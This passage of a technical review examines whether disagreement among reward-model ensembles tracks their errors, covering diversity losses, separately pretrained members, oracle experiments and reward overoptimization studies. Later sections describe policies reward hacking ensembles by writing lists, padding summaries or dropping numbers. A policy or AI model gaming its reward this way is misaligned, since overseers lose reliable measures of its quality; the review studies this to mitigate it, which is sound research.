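The experiment measured average losses, so its results don't rule out that the extra disagreement was better at ranking predictions by their error. A test of scale could mislead here, because the penalty widens the ensemble's intervals while leaving the pooled prediction about as wrong as before, which would make an overconfident ensemble look better calibrated. Multiplying the ensemble's disagreement by a constant would do the same without making the members worse.

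Hofman and colleagues tested another diversity loss, DARE, which makes the networks' weights as large as possible while they still fit the training data. The aim is to make the networks' predictions fail in different ways on unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, DARE scored 0.879 for near images and 0.914 for far ones. It too did not improve on the ordinary full ensemble, whose members trained separately and which scored 0.901 and 0.928.

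Moderate pressure to differ can still help when the members share a backbone. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, Şuteu and Şerban (2026) built ensembles whose members share all their main weights but have their own heads and give the shared features different importance. One setting controls how much these importances differ, and an intermediate value gave the best trade-off between accuracy and calibration on a 100-class image dataset. They report that their ensembles match or beat full ensembles with a fraction of the parameters and stay calibrated on corrupted images, but are weaker at detecting unfamiliar inputs. This weakness is expected when members can only reweight the same features, and it matters most for a reward predictor with large gaps in its labels.

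With reward predictors, a diversity loss could be applied only to the unlabelled episodes, where there are no labels to conflict with it, an option these experiments lacked. The members would then disagree on those episodes without fitting the labels any worse. But how much they disagreed would depend on the strength of the loss, and it would still be necessary to test whether they disagreed more on episodes with larger errors.

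### Different pretrained models

The remaining remedy is to stop sharing the backbone. Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, proposed this for image tasks with too few labels to train a network from scratch. Every member has to start from pretrained weights, so random initialization can't make them differ, and they used different pretrained models instead. Their method ranks the available models by how well a simple nearest-neighbour classifier works on each one's features. It then fine-tunes the best ones and builds the ensemble by repeatedly adding the member that most improves its predictions on validation data.

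On 19 tasks, these ensembles matched or beat the best earlier results with much less computation per prediction, even when the method had to choose from more than 2,000 pretrained models. They were also more robust to changes in the images. These results are evidence that using different backbones improves predictions when labels are few, a situation close to that of a reward predictor. They only indirectly support using disagreement between ensemble members to find errors.

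There is a good reason to expect that disagreement to be useful, however, because different backbones can lack different features. Take the robot that earns 10 for gripping a block and 0 for hovering in front of it, with equal numbers of both among the labels. Suppose that two backbones can't tell the cases apart and a third can. For a real grasp, the members predict about 5, 5 and 10. The mean is wrong by 3.3 and the disagreement is 2.9. Three heads on either of the first two backbones would agree on about 5. (Pretrain ensembles of reward models apply the same idea with backbones that differ only in their random seeds.)

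A result from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues seems to confirm this. They paired language models from two generations of the Qwen family, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which differ in training data and methods. At the largest size, spread explained 54% of the variation in error, more than in any family whose members differed only in their seeds. One model's entropy explained 10%. But they used a larger Qwen2.5 model as the stand-in for the truth. If the smaller Qwen2.5 model resembles the larger one, any difference between the two generations counts as an error by Qwen3, so the 54% is probably too high.

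Members with different backbones can also differ a lot in quality. A weak member disagrees with good ones wherever it is wrong, which adds disagreement that doesn't help detect the others' errors. The selection step of Mustafa and colleagues would tend to leave out such a member, but it needs labelled validation data, and someone with 16 labelled episodes has few to spare.

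## Disagreement compared with known error in language reward models

Human comparisons do not provide a true reward to check a language reward model against. In the earliest direct test, Gleave and Irving avoided this problem by using one trained model in place of the human judges. They designed the test to explain why their attempt to use disagreement to choose which summaries to label had not helped.

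### The attempt to choose labels

Stiennon and colleagues collected the data in 2020 by asking people which of two machine-written summaries was better. The dataset has 92,858 comparisons for training and 50,719 for testing, all of Reddit post summaries, plus 2,284 comparisons of news article summaries for testing on unfamiliar text. Gleave and Irving estimate that collecting 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person over four years of full-time work.

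Each ensemble member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model, in one of three sizes (117 million, 417 million or 1.3 billion parameters). The researchers replaced its last layer with a randomly initialized linear layer that outputs a reward, then fine-tuned the whole network. They also bootstrapped the data by giving each comparison a weight of 0 or 2, with equal probability, separately for each member. These weights stayed fixed throughout training, so each member learned from about half of the comparisons.

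Each human label for the 417-million-parameter ensemble was requested for one of 16 randomly drawn comparisons, up to a total of 4,096 labels. One rule selected the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most, and another selected the one with a predicted probability closest to 0.5. A third, Thompson sampling, selected the comparison to which a randomly chosen member gave the highest reward. None of the rules significantly beat random selection, with 1,024 labels or with 4,096, on Reddit posts or on news articles. Christiano and colleagues had reported gains from a similar variance rule in robotics and Atari tasks in 2017.

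The test could have missed a small benefit. A model of this size trained on the full dataset agreed with the human labels only 61.8% of the time (±3 points), compared with 50% for guessing. Better selection could therefore add at most about 12 points, and training on randomly chosen comparisons already achieves some of that gain. With five random seeds per rule, an improvement of about one point would be hard to detect. Thompson sampling was also an odd choice for this purpose, since it selects for high rewards rather than for comparisons the model would learn from.

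Gleave and Irving also caution that their rules could only pick from existing pairs of summaries, and that newly written pairs might have been more informative.

### An oracle in place of the judges

The failure may have occurred because the disagreement was a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty, because the selection rules used it badly, or because the comparisons were all about equally informative. The ensemble's overall probabilities matched human choices well, and did so even better with larger models and more data, so they were not the problem.

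To test disagreement directly, the researchers trained a reward model, the oracle, on the full human dataset. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, with labels sampled from the oracle's predictions. If the oracle gave the first summary a 0.7 chance of winning, the label favoured that summary with probability 0.7. This meant they knew the true probability for every pair, including the label noise. They measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, and disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities.

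The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three ensemble members to 0.36 with 42, and it was modestly higher in larger models. Bootstrapping usually raised it slightly, but the confidence intervals with and without bootstrapping overlapped at all three model sizes. Gleave and Irving square the highest correlation and say that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variance in error, though strictly this is the variance in the ranks. They conclude that poor uncertainty estimates were largely responsible for the failure to choose useful labels.

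That conclusion is plausible, but a correlation of this size still has some value. If we treat both quantities as roughly normal, the highest-disagreement pair out of 16 would have an error somewhere between the 60th and 70th percentile on average, compared with the 50th for a randomly chosen pair. This gain is small, and the accuracy measurements were too noisy to show a small effect.

### How high an ideal ensemble would score

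As the linear model showed, even an ideal ensemble has a correlation below 1, because each actual error depends partly on chance. A correlation of 0.36 is therefore less poor than a comparison with 1 suggests.

A simple case shows how much this matters. Let half of the pairs have a typical error $k$ times as large as the other half, with normally distributed errors, and let the ensemble's disagreement equal the typical error exactly. The chance that a pair from the uncertain half has a larger error than one from the other half is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan k$. The rank correlation is then

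$$\rho=\sqrt3\left(\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan k-\frac12\right)$$

| Typical error, uncertain half ÷ other half | Rank correlation of an ideal ensemble |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.76 |

The oracle result is therefore roughly what a perfect ensemble would achieve if typical errors differed by a factor of two between the halves, or what a poor ensemble would achieve if they differed by much more. These cases can't be distinguished by rank correlation alone. One could instead sort the pairs by disagreement, divide them into groups, and compare each group's average error with its average disagreement, since averaging removes most of the chance variation in individual errors.

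The number of members also affects the score. With $K$ members, the measured variance on one pair is typically off by a fraction $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$ of its true value, which is 100% for three members and 22% for 42. Gleave and Irving extrapolate from the rise between those sizes and suggest that ensembles of thousands might be good enough. But if extra members help only by making the variance less noisy, a rough calculation from the two reported correlations gives a ceiling of about 0.37, which 42 members nearly reached. More members of the same kind would then add little, although members that differ in some new way could still raise the ceiling.

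### Shared pretraining and other explanations

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. In their view, fine-tuning saves labels by keeping the reward model close to what the language model has already learned, but this also removes the variety that disagreement depends on. They recommend training several language models or building uncertainty into pretraining. They did not compare separately pretrained members, so the explanation remained a conjecture in their paper.

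Sharing parameters reduces disagreement, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured in language models. But this explanation works only if sharing hides more of the uncertainty on some pairs than on others, because a uniform reduction would leave the rank correlation unchanged. Uneven hiding could easily happen when the pretrained features capture one difference between summaries and miss another. In Singh's robot simulator, however, disagreement ranked errors well even though the ensemble members shared most of their parameters.

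The narrow task may matter just as much. Every training pair contained two summaries of a Reddit post, and the posts covered different subjects but called for the same kind of judgment. If the ensemble was about equally uncertain about most pairs, even an ideal measure would have ranked them badly. Gleave and Irving list the narrow task as a limitation and note that random selection may be a strong baseline for it. They propose estimating the best possible result, for example by greedily choosing the labels that most improve accuracy on held-out comparisons. Disagreement could be more informative on a varied archive of robot episodes, where some kinds of behaviour may have many labels and others none.

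A third possible source of distortion is the oracle, though if anything it made the test easier. It was a learned model, presumably from the same family as the ensemble's members, and its labels followed a function that such a network can represent. The researchers' full-data models agreed with people only 61% to 65% of the time on Reddit posts. When the members missed an aspect of a good summary that human judges respond to, it did not count as an error if the oracle missed it too. The correlation with errors about human preferences could therefore be lower than 0.36.

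The choice of error measure probably matters less. KL divergence gives extra weight to mistakes near 0 and 1, but the variance of probabilities does not, which somewhat lowers the correlation between disagreement and error. If the ensemble predicts 0.5 and the oracle 0.6, the divergence is 0.02. If they predict 0.95 and 0.85, the gap is the same but the divergence is 0.05 or 0.07, depending on the direction of the calculation. Most pairs were probably far from the extremes, though, because a well-calibrated model that is right 61% to 65% of the time has an average confidence in the same range.

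Shared pretraining and the narrow task remain the serious candidate explanations, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. Repeating it with separately pretrained members, on the same pairs and with the same oracle, would test the effect of shared pretraining while keeping the task fixed.

### Four methods compared on large datasets

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) is a broader comparison, with larger models and no oracle. It covers four ways of attaching an uncertainty $u$ to a predicted reward $r$:

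- Several small neural heads on one frozen backbone. A penalty keeps each head close to its own random starting weights, so that the heads stay different.
- Several low-rank adapters on one language model, each with its own linear head.
- A single language model trained directly on the comparisons, whose reward for a reply depends on how much more probable training has made that reply. Switching off random units before the last layer gives a spread of rewards.
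- A single linear head on frozen features, with a normal prior on its weights. Here $u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$, where $z$ holds the reply's features and $H$ adds up the feature differences in the labelled pairs, plus a term for the prior.

The last method uses the same algebra as the linear model with a known posterior, and needs no ensemble.

Every method gives each reply an interval, $r\pm\beta u$, where $\beta$ is a scaling factor. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two replies do not overlap. A useful model should be confident when it is right and unconfident when it is wrong. To combine this with accuracy, the framework uses the score

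$$RS_\alpha=\frac{CT}{T+\alpha F}-\frac{CF}{F+\alpha T}$$

where $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ are the numbers of confident predictions among them. With $\alpha=0$, only the pattern of confidence counts. With $\alpha=1$, accuracy has much more influence. The main comparison uses $\alpha=0.2$.

This score is a weak test of whether disagreement is larger where labels are missing. In a made-up set of 200 pairs, judges prefer the better reply with probability 0.9 on half the pairs and 0.55 on the other half. A model that predicts these probabilities exactly is right on about 145 pairs.

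| Model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervals | 145 | 55 | 0.27 |
| The same interval width for every reply | 90 | 10 | 0.46 |
| No intervals, but right on 170 pairs | 170 | 30 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the intervals are wide enough to overlap on close comparisons but not on clear ones. They all have the same width, so they contain no information about what the model has yet to learn, but they still raise the score from 0.27 to 0.46. In the third row, a more accurate model with no uncertainty estimate scores even higher.

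The overlap test can also make the opposite error, because comparisons don't determine the constant offset in each member's scores. In the earlier example of two members whose scores differ by a constant 10, both put the second reply ahead by 2. Yet their disagreement of 7.07 on each reply makes the intervals overlap at $\beta=1$, so the prediction counts as unconfident. *RewardUQ* centres the rewards of its two ensembles during training, which reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out.

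The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but it scored lower than the ensemble of small heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most. The two methods with frozen backbones did much better when the backbone had already been trained as a reward model, and worse than the other two methods when it was a general language model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to their overconfidence.

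All four methods were similarly well calibrated, partly because tuning had excluded settings with poor calibration on validation data. The effect of the starting model is hard to interpret as a finding about uncertainty, because a better starting model raises accuracy, which the score rewards.

The greater difficulty for someone with few labels is that these experiments used far more data. The three training sets contained about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and the specialised starting models had already been trained on around 26 million. Sixteen labelled episodes would be about one four-thousandth of the smallest set. A backbone trained on a related reward may well help when labels are scarce, but these experiments don't test that, and such a backbone may not exist for a new robot task.

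### Ten heads on one frozen backbone

The appendices of *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, both by Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, describe the same ensemble of ten reward models. The first paper gives the ensemble's average variance on four test sets, for the raw reward of the preferred reply and for the difference in reward between the two replies. Rewards are on a scale from 1 to 20.

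The last column below is a further calculation of the correlation $c$ between the two replies' rewards across the ensemble members. If both rewards have variance $v$, their difference has variance $2v(1-c)$. Solving for $c$ shows how much of the variation in a raw reward is common to both replies.

| Test set | Variance of raw reward | Variance of difference | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
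| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 0.72 |
| Chat, hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

Between 72% and 99% of the variation in a raw reward therefore cancels when we compare two replies to the same prompt. On reasoning questions, the members' raw scores differ by about 2 points, but the members agree almost perfectly on the difference between the two replies' scores. Disagreement measured on raw rewards would make the ensemble look nearly as uncertain about reasoning as about safety. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* calls the variance of the differences substantial, which is fair for chat but not for reasoning.

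According to the appendices, the ten models were linear heads on one frozen backbone, though both papers describe them as independently trained. The researchers first trained a whole two-billion-parameter model with a single head on about 50,000 comparisons. They then froze everything below the head, attached nine more heads, and trained all ten. Each head has 2,048 weights, so the ensemble has 20,480 trainable parameters. Because the backbone was frozen, this stage took 7 hours, compared with 51 hours for the first model.

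Ten such heads can disagree only about how to weigh the same 2,048 features. Their disagreement may also reflect unfinished training more than a lack of labels. The heads trained for 2,060 steps with a learning rate that declined from 0.00001. The optimizer, a version of Adam, changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight could move by about 0.01 in total. A common default gives a layer of this width random starting weights with a standard deviation of about 0.013. If the heads started with similar weights, much of that randomness remained after training, even in directions that the labels could have determined.

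The variance table measures spread, not error, but both papers also test policies against a separate reward model that they treat as the truth. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* trained 80 policies with the ordinary penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and another 80 with that penalty multiplied by the ensemble's variance. The share of policies that did worse than the starting policy was 29% in the first group and 5% in the second. However, the raw variance averaged more than 4 in the paper's measurements, so multiplying by it probably made the penalty several times stronger overall. A comparison with a constant multiplier of the same average size would show whether knowing where the ensemble disagreed helped.

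*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* reports a second experiment with 20 heads, this time on a backbone that kept training, and with only about 9,200 comparisons as training data. Each policy learned from one head's reward, centred and divided by the variance of the other 19 heads. Across five distances from the starting policy, a seven-billion-parameter policy did worse than it had at the start in 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 28% to 64% with the unadjusted reward. Dividing by the variance clearly helped a smaller policy only at larger distances. Subtracting a tenth of the variance from the reward, instead of dividing by the variance, made almost no difference to either policy.

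This is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on one head, but it is weaker evidence about the ensemble's mean. A single head's error includes its deviation from the other heads, which is naturally larger where the heads disagree. Averaging the 20 heads would remove most of that deviation without any uncertainty estimate. The experiment doesn't show that disagreement can be used to locate the remaining error, which the heads share.

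### Fewer labels

None of these experiments measures how the rank correlation changes as the number of labels falls. Gleave and Irving came closest, with known error and a reduced training set, but they don't state how many comparisons they used to train the ensembles in the oracle test. In their runs with 1,024 and 4,096 labels, they measured accuracy.

Fewer labels do not necessarily make disagreement less reliable. The two-dimensional linear model from earlier gives the correlation an ideal ensemble would achieve. All the labels are on the first axis, the test episodes are split evenly between the two axes, and the prior and noise variances are 1 and 0.25, as before.

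| Labels on the first axis | Posterior standard deviation, first axis | Posterior standard deviation, second axis | Ideal rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.73 |

With no labels, the ensemble's uncertainty is the same everywhere, so it provides no ranking. The ideal correlation rises as labels accumulate on one axis while the other gets none. If the same labels were spread evenly over both axes, the correlation would stay at zero no matter how many there were.

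A study of label scarcity would therefore have to vary the number of labels and how unevenly they cover the episodes, and report the ideal correlation next to the measured one. It would also need several random draws of the labelled set at each size, because with 16 labels the result could depend heavily on which 16 they are. A simulator with known returns would make this easy for robot episodes. For language, an oracle can supply as many labels as needed, as long as it comes from a different pretrained model than the ensemble.

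## Ensembles under optimization: separate and shared pretraining

Gleave and Irving measured disagreement on existing summaries. A policy in training generates its own replies and learns to produce those with the highest predicted reward, including replies unlike any that a judge has labelled. Training a policy against an ensemble is therefore a hard test of disagreement as an uncertainty estimate, because the policy shifts towards replies whose reward the ensemble overestimates.

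### How optimization finds shared errors

The simplest form of optimization is best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. A reply can be selected because it is good or because the predictor overrates it, so selected replies are overrated on average even if the errors over all replies average zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in training generally, where a reward model can be accurate on average over its comparisons while optimization concentrates on regions where its error is large and positive.

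Averaging the members' scores reduces this overrating but leaves the part they share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a bound on what remains. If the ensemble mean's error has variance $v$ across replies to a prompt, and its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the winner out of $K$ replies is overrated on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

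plus an offset that is the same for every reply to that prompt. Here $v$ is the squared error from the earlier formula for correlated errors, with no bias. For five members with a variance of 1 and the best of 64 replies, the bound is 1.3 if their errors are uncorrelated and 2.8 if the correlation is 0.9.

Disagreement may not reveal this. Suppose the members' errors are normally distributed, with equal variances and equal correlations, and don't depend on the reply's quality. The error of the mean is then statistically independent of the differences between members, so picking the reply with the highest mean raises the expected error without changing the expected disagreement. The table gives the result for five members when the true quality of the replies also has a variance of 1.

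| Correlation between members' errors | Typical disagreement | Average overrating, random reply | Average overrating, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0 | 1.6 |

In a real ensemble, the errors are larger on some kinds of reply than on others. Optimization selects replies with large errors more often, so it raises disagreement if the members also differ more on those replies. Any method that uses disagreement to limit optimization depends on this increase.

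Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect the shared part of the members' error. Subtracting any amount from a reply's true quality and adding it to every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If five members all score a reply 7, it may be worth 7, or it may be worth 2 and overrated by 5. Telling these cases apart requires an outside measure of quality.

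Researchers usually measure how strongly a policy has been optimized by its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-*n* sampling this is at most $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, or 3.2 for 64 replies. The same formula gives 8.0 for picking the highest-scoring episode from an archive of 8,000. But this selection can only turn up mistakes already in the archive. Reinforcement learning changes the policy and can produce new ones, so the training reward normally includes a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which keeps the policy near its starting point.

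### A favourable result with a gold reward model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles in a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judges. It labels the comparisons used to train smaller reward models and then scores the policy's replies, so the true reward of every reply is known. Overoptimization occurs when the predicted reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

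The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. For each of 46,000 prompts, a starting policy wrote two replies and the gold model picked the better one. In one version of the data, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate how often human judges disagree. Each ensemble had five members, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data. They differed only in the random starting weights of the reward head and the order of the data.

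Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the members' rewards $R_1,\dots,R_k$:

- the mean
- the lowest reward that any member gives
- the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance between members

Using the lowest reward from any member avoids overrating a reply as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it. The variance penalty lowers the score of replies that only some members rate highly. Neither rule helps if every member overrates a reply by a similar amount.

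With best-of-*n* sampling of up to 12,500 replies per prompt, all three rules improved the final gold reward over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two conservative rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, for which Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to hurt performance. The paper concludes that conservative ensembles can effectively counter overoptimization.

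Comparing the variance penalty with the mean is a better test of whether disagreement tracks error than comparing either with a single model, because both rules benefit from averaging. The next table shows how often each rule's final replies beat those from single reward models with 25% label noise, according to the gold model.

| Optimization | Reward model size | Mean | Mean minus variance penalty |
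|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | 7M | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-*n* | 44M | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-*n* | 1.3B | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7M | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3B | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-*n* sampling, most of the gain came from averaging. Under PPO, which can move the policy further, the penalty added 7 or 8 points. This is evidence that the disagreement contained some information about which replies the ensemble overrated.

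As one would hope, the variance between members almost tripled during training with clean labels when PPO maximised the mean, but rose only slightly under the variance penalty. With noisy labels, it started much higher, then grew about 2.5 times under the mean and about 20% under the penalty. So the policy drifted towards replies on which even these closely related members disagreed. The paper doesn't report whether replies with more variance had larger errors than others from the same stage of training.

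A standard accuracy check reveals little about such errors. According to the appendix, the five 44-million-parameter members had similar validation losses, and the one with the highest loss was not among those that overoptimized.

Ensembles can help even when their members are less independent. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three linear heads on one shared 1.3-billion-parameter backbone and trained a policy against them with PPO, using a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. The gold reward held up better than with a single reward model. Linear heads on one backbone can't disagree about features that the backbone lacks, so this improvement gives little evidence about whether their disagreement would reveal errors caused by those missing features.

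### Varying the pretraining seed

The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles all came from one pretrained model. Gleave and Irving had suspected that this makes disagreement between members uninformative, and Eisenstein and colleagues built the reward models needed to test this. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The five models at each size differed only in a random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

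A pretrain ensemble takes one reward model from each of the five pretrained models. A finetune ensemble takes all five from the same one.

There were three tasks. In TL;DR, the policy summarised Reddit posts, and in the helpfulness task it wrote the assistant's next turn in a dialogue. Both used human comparisons as labels. The third task rewarded summaries of news articles for consistency with the article, using a classifier trained on single examples instead of comparisons.

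On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate at each size. For TL;DR, accuracy averaged 65.8%, 69.3% and 71.4% at the three sizes, with standard deviations of 0.8 points or less.

The differences appeared when one XL reward model chose the best of 64 summaries and the others scored its choices. A random summary scored 0.67 on average.

| Who scores the chosen summaries | Average reward |
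|---|---|
| The model that chose them | 2.88 |
| Models with the same pretraining seed | 2.63 |
| Models with a different pretraining seed | 2.35 |

About 11% of the apparent improvement disappears when it is measured with another model from the same pretrained network, and 24% when it is measured with a separately pretrained model. Models from the same pretrained network share some of the errors of the model used for choosing, so they miss more than half of the overrating that a separately pretrained model detects. The 24% is a lower bound, because all 25 models were trained on the same comparisons and can share errors from them.

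Two XL models with the same pretraining seed picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, and two with different seeds did so in 26%. As the policy trained with reinforcement learning, the members' rankings of its replies also became less alike, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining.

This confirms half of Gleave and Irving's conjecture. Ensemble members that share pretraining disagree less than separately pretrained ones, and the gap is larger on the replies the policy moves toward during optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues didn't measure whether the additional disagreement from separate pretraining ranks replies by error any better.

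### Win rates and the KL penalty

To judge the policies, they fine-tuned a much larger T5 model, XXL, on the same human data and counted how often it scored the optimized reply higher than one from the starting policy. The results below are for best-of-64 sampling on TL;DR.

| Size | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation |
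|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| Large | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 84.7% |
| XL | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% |

At every size, switching from a finetune ensemble to a pretrain ensemble raised the win rate about as much as switching from a single model to a finetune ensemble, or more. Subtracting the members' disagreement from their mean helped by one point at the smallest size and hurt slightly at the other two. On the helpfulness task, the plain mean of a pretrain ensemble beat the penalized version at all three sizes. Separately pretrained members therefore make a better average, as one would expect if their errors are less correlated, but the gain doesn't come from penalizing their disagreement.

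Reinforcement learning optimized the policies much further and exposed outright reward hacking. The table gives the XXL model's average reward for TL;DR policies trained against the mean. A smaller weight on the KL penalty lets the policy optimize harder.

| Size | KL penalty weight | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
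| Base | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| Large | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| Large | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| XL | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| XL | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With base models, weakening the penalty made all three policies worse. With large models, it hurt the policies trained on a single model or a finetune ensemble but improved the one trained on a pretrain ensemble. At the XL size, all three policies improved, and the two kinds of ensemble scored nearly the same. The benefit of separate pretraining under reinforcement learning was clearest where the individual reward models were weakest, at least as measured by this evaluator.

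The XXL model learned from the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also had PaLM-2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, choose between replies. It too chose the ensembles' replies over those of single models. It rated pretrain ensembles significantly higher than finetune ensembles on best-of-64 summaries, but the difference was not significant on the helpfulness task. PaLM-2 also detected more reward hacking under reinforcement learning than the XXL model had, which suggests that an evaluator trained on the same data as the ensembles misses some of this reward hacking.

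### Failures that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined what policies learned to write by training them against pretrain ensembles of large models, and against each member separately, and tracking simple statistics of the text.

Several changes in the outputs occurred despite separate pretraining. In the helpfulness task, the share of answers formatted as a list rose from about 8% in the human data to about 50%. In TL;DR, the length of summaries and their longest overlap with the original post both doubled. In the factuality task, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, since a vague summary has fewer details that could contradict the article.

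These failures can combine a large error with little disagreement because disagreement measures differences in how much the members reward a feature. Suppose a list doesn't make a reply any better, but five members raise the reward for one by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The mean overrates every list by 1.0, while the standard deviation is only 0.16. Subtracting the standard deviation still leaves a bonus of 0.84. Removing the bonus would require a penalty more than six times as large, which would also punish many good replies on which the members differ. If few labels concern long lists or bloated summaries, they provide little evidence against the bonus, so the members extrapolate in the same direction.

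The human data explain some of these biases better than others. Annotators' preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones and contained slightly more copied text, and optimization greatly exaggerated both differences. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the members must have learned that bias less directly.

The evidence that the members agreed is also stronger for some failures than for others. Only three of the five members, along with the ensemble, produced policies that used lists about half the time. The other two members may have scored lists lower, in which case a disagreement penalty might have had some disagreement to penalize. For length and missing numbers, all the members pushed their policies in the same direction. The ensemble in these tests used the plain mean, and the paper doesn't report how much the members disagreed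 on the failed outputs. The disagreement was probably small relative to the error, but this is inferred from the members' behaviour.

The factuality task also shows that separate pretraining matters less when there is an easy exploit. Ensembles gave only small improvements there, and pretrain ensembles did about as well as finetune ensembles. The researchers suggest that all the models reward the same simple strategy of writing less.

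### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

The results conflict less than the titles suggest. In both papers, ensembles beat single reward models, but reinforcement learning could still overoptimize the ensembles if the KL penalty was too weak. The disagreement is about whether the remaining overoptimization is minor.

The source of the labels probably explains much of it. Coste and colleagues used a neural network to label the comparisons, so the members were learning a function that another network could represent. Their label noise came from random reversals, which don't favour long replies or lists. Human judgments can contain consistent biases, such as a mild preference for longer summaries, and every member that learns from those judgments picks up the same bias.

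The evaluators also differed. The gold model defined the truth, so its biases could not count as errors. If it scored long answers higher, a policy that wrote long answers was doing well. Eisenstein and colleagues also used a fine-tuned evaluator, whose scores for pretrain ensembles fell only at the smallest size. They would have reached a more favourable conclusion had they relied on it alone, but they found the shared failures by counting lists, characters and numbers.

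Eisenstein and colleagues also raise an objection about training length. Coste and colleagues plotted each policy's gold reward against its KL divergence during training. A policy partway through training may not have found the highest reward available at that KL divergence, so the plots could understate its ability to exploit the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained a separate policy for each penalty weight for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence. This explanation is less convincing, because Coste and colleagues extended one experiment from 3,000 to 10,000 steps and the conservative ensembles remained stable. The two papers' step counts aren't directly comparable, but the longer run showed no sign that collapse was merely delayed.

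### Policies that search for disagreement

Later work trained policies to produce replies on which reward models disagree, which tests whether the reward is wrong when disagreement is high.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models with different random seeds on labels from a gold model. On ordinary replies from the starting policy, the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05, so disagreement gave almost no indication of quality. They then trained a policy to write replies that the first model scored above average and the second scored low. Among these replies, the correlation was −0.70. Because the first model's scores were similar in both sets, a low gold score among these replies means that the first model made a large error.

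The contrast fits the earlier point about ideal correlations. Ordinary replies may all have about the same uncertainty, while a policy that seeks out disagreement produces replies whose uncertainty varies more. But the search rewards the policy for a low score from the second model, so it can't find replies that both models overrate. The result therefore shows that one model can often detect another's errors, but it doesn't measure how many errors the two models share.

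Bukharin and colleagues nonetheless improved the reward models by adding about 1,000 of these replies to the training data as rejected examples and repeating the process. Policies could then train against the improved models for three times as many steps without showing reward hacking.

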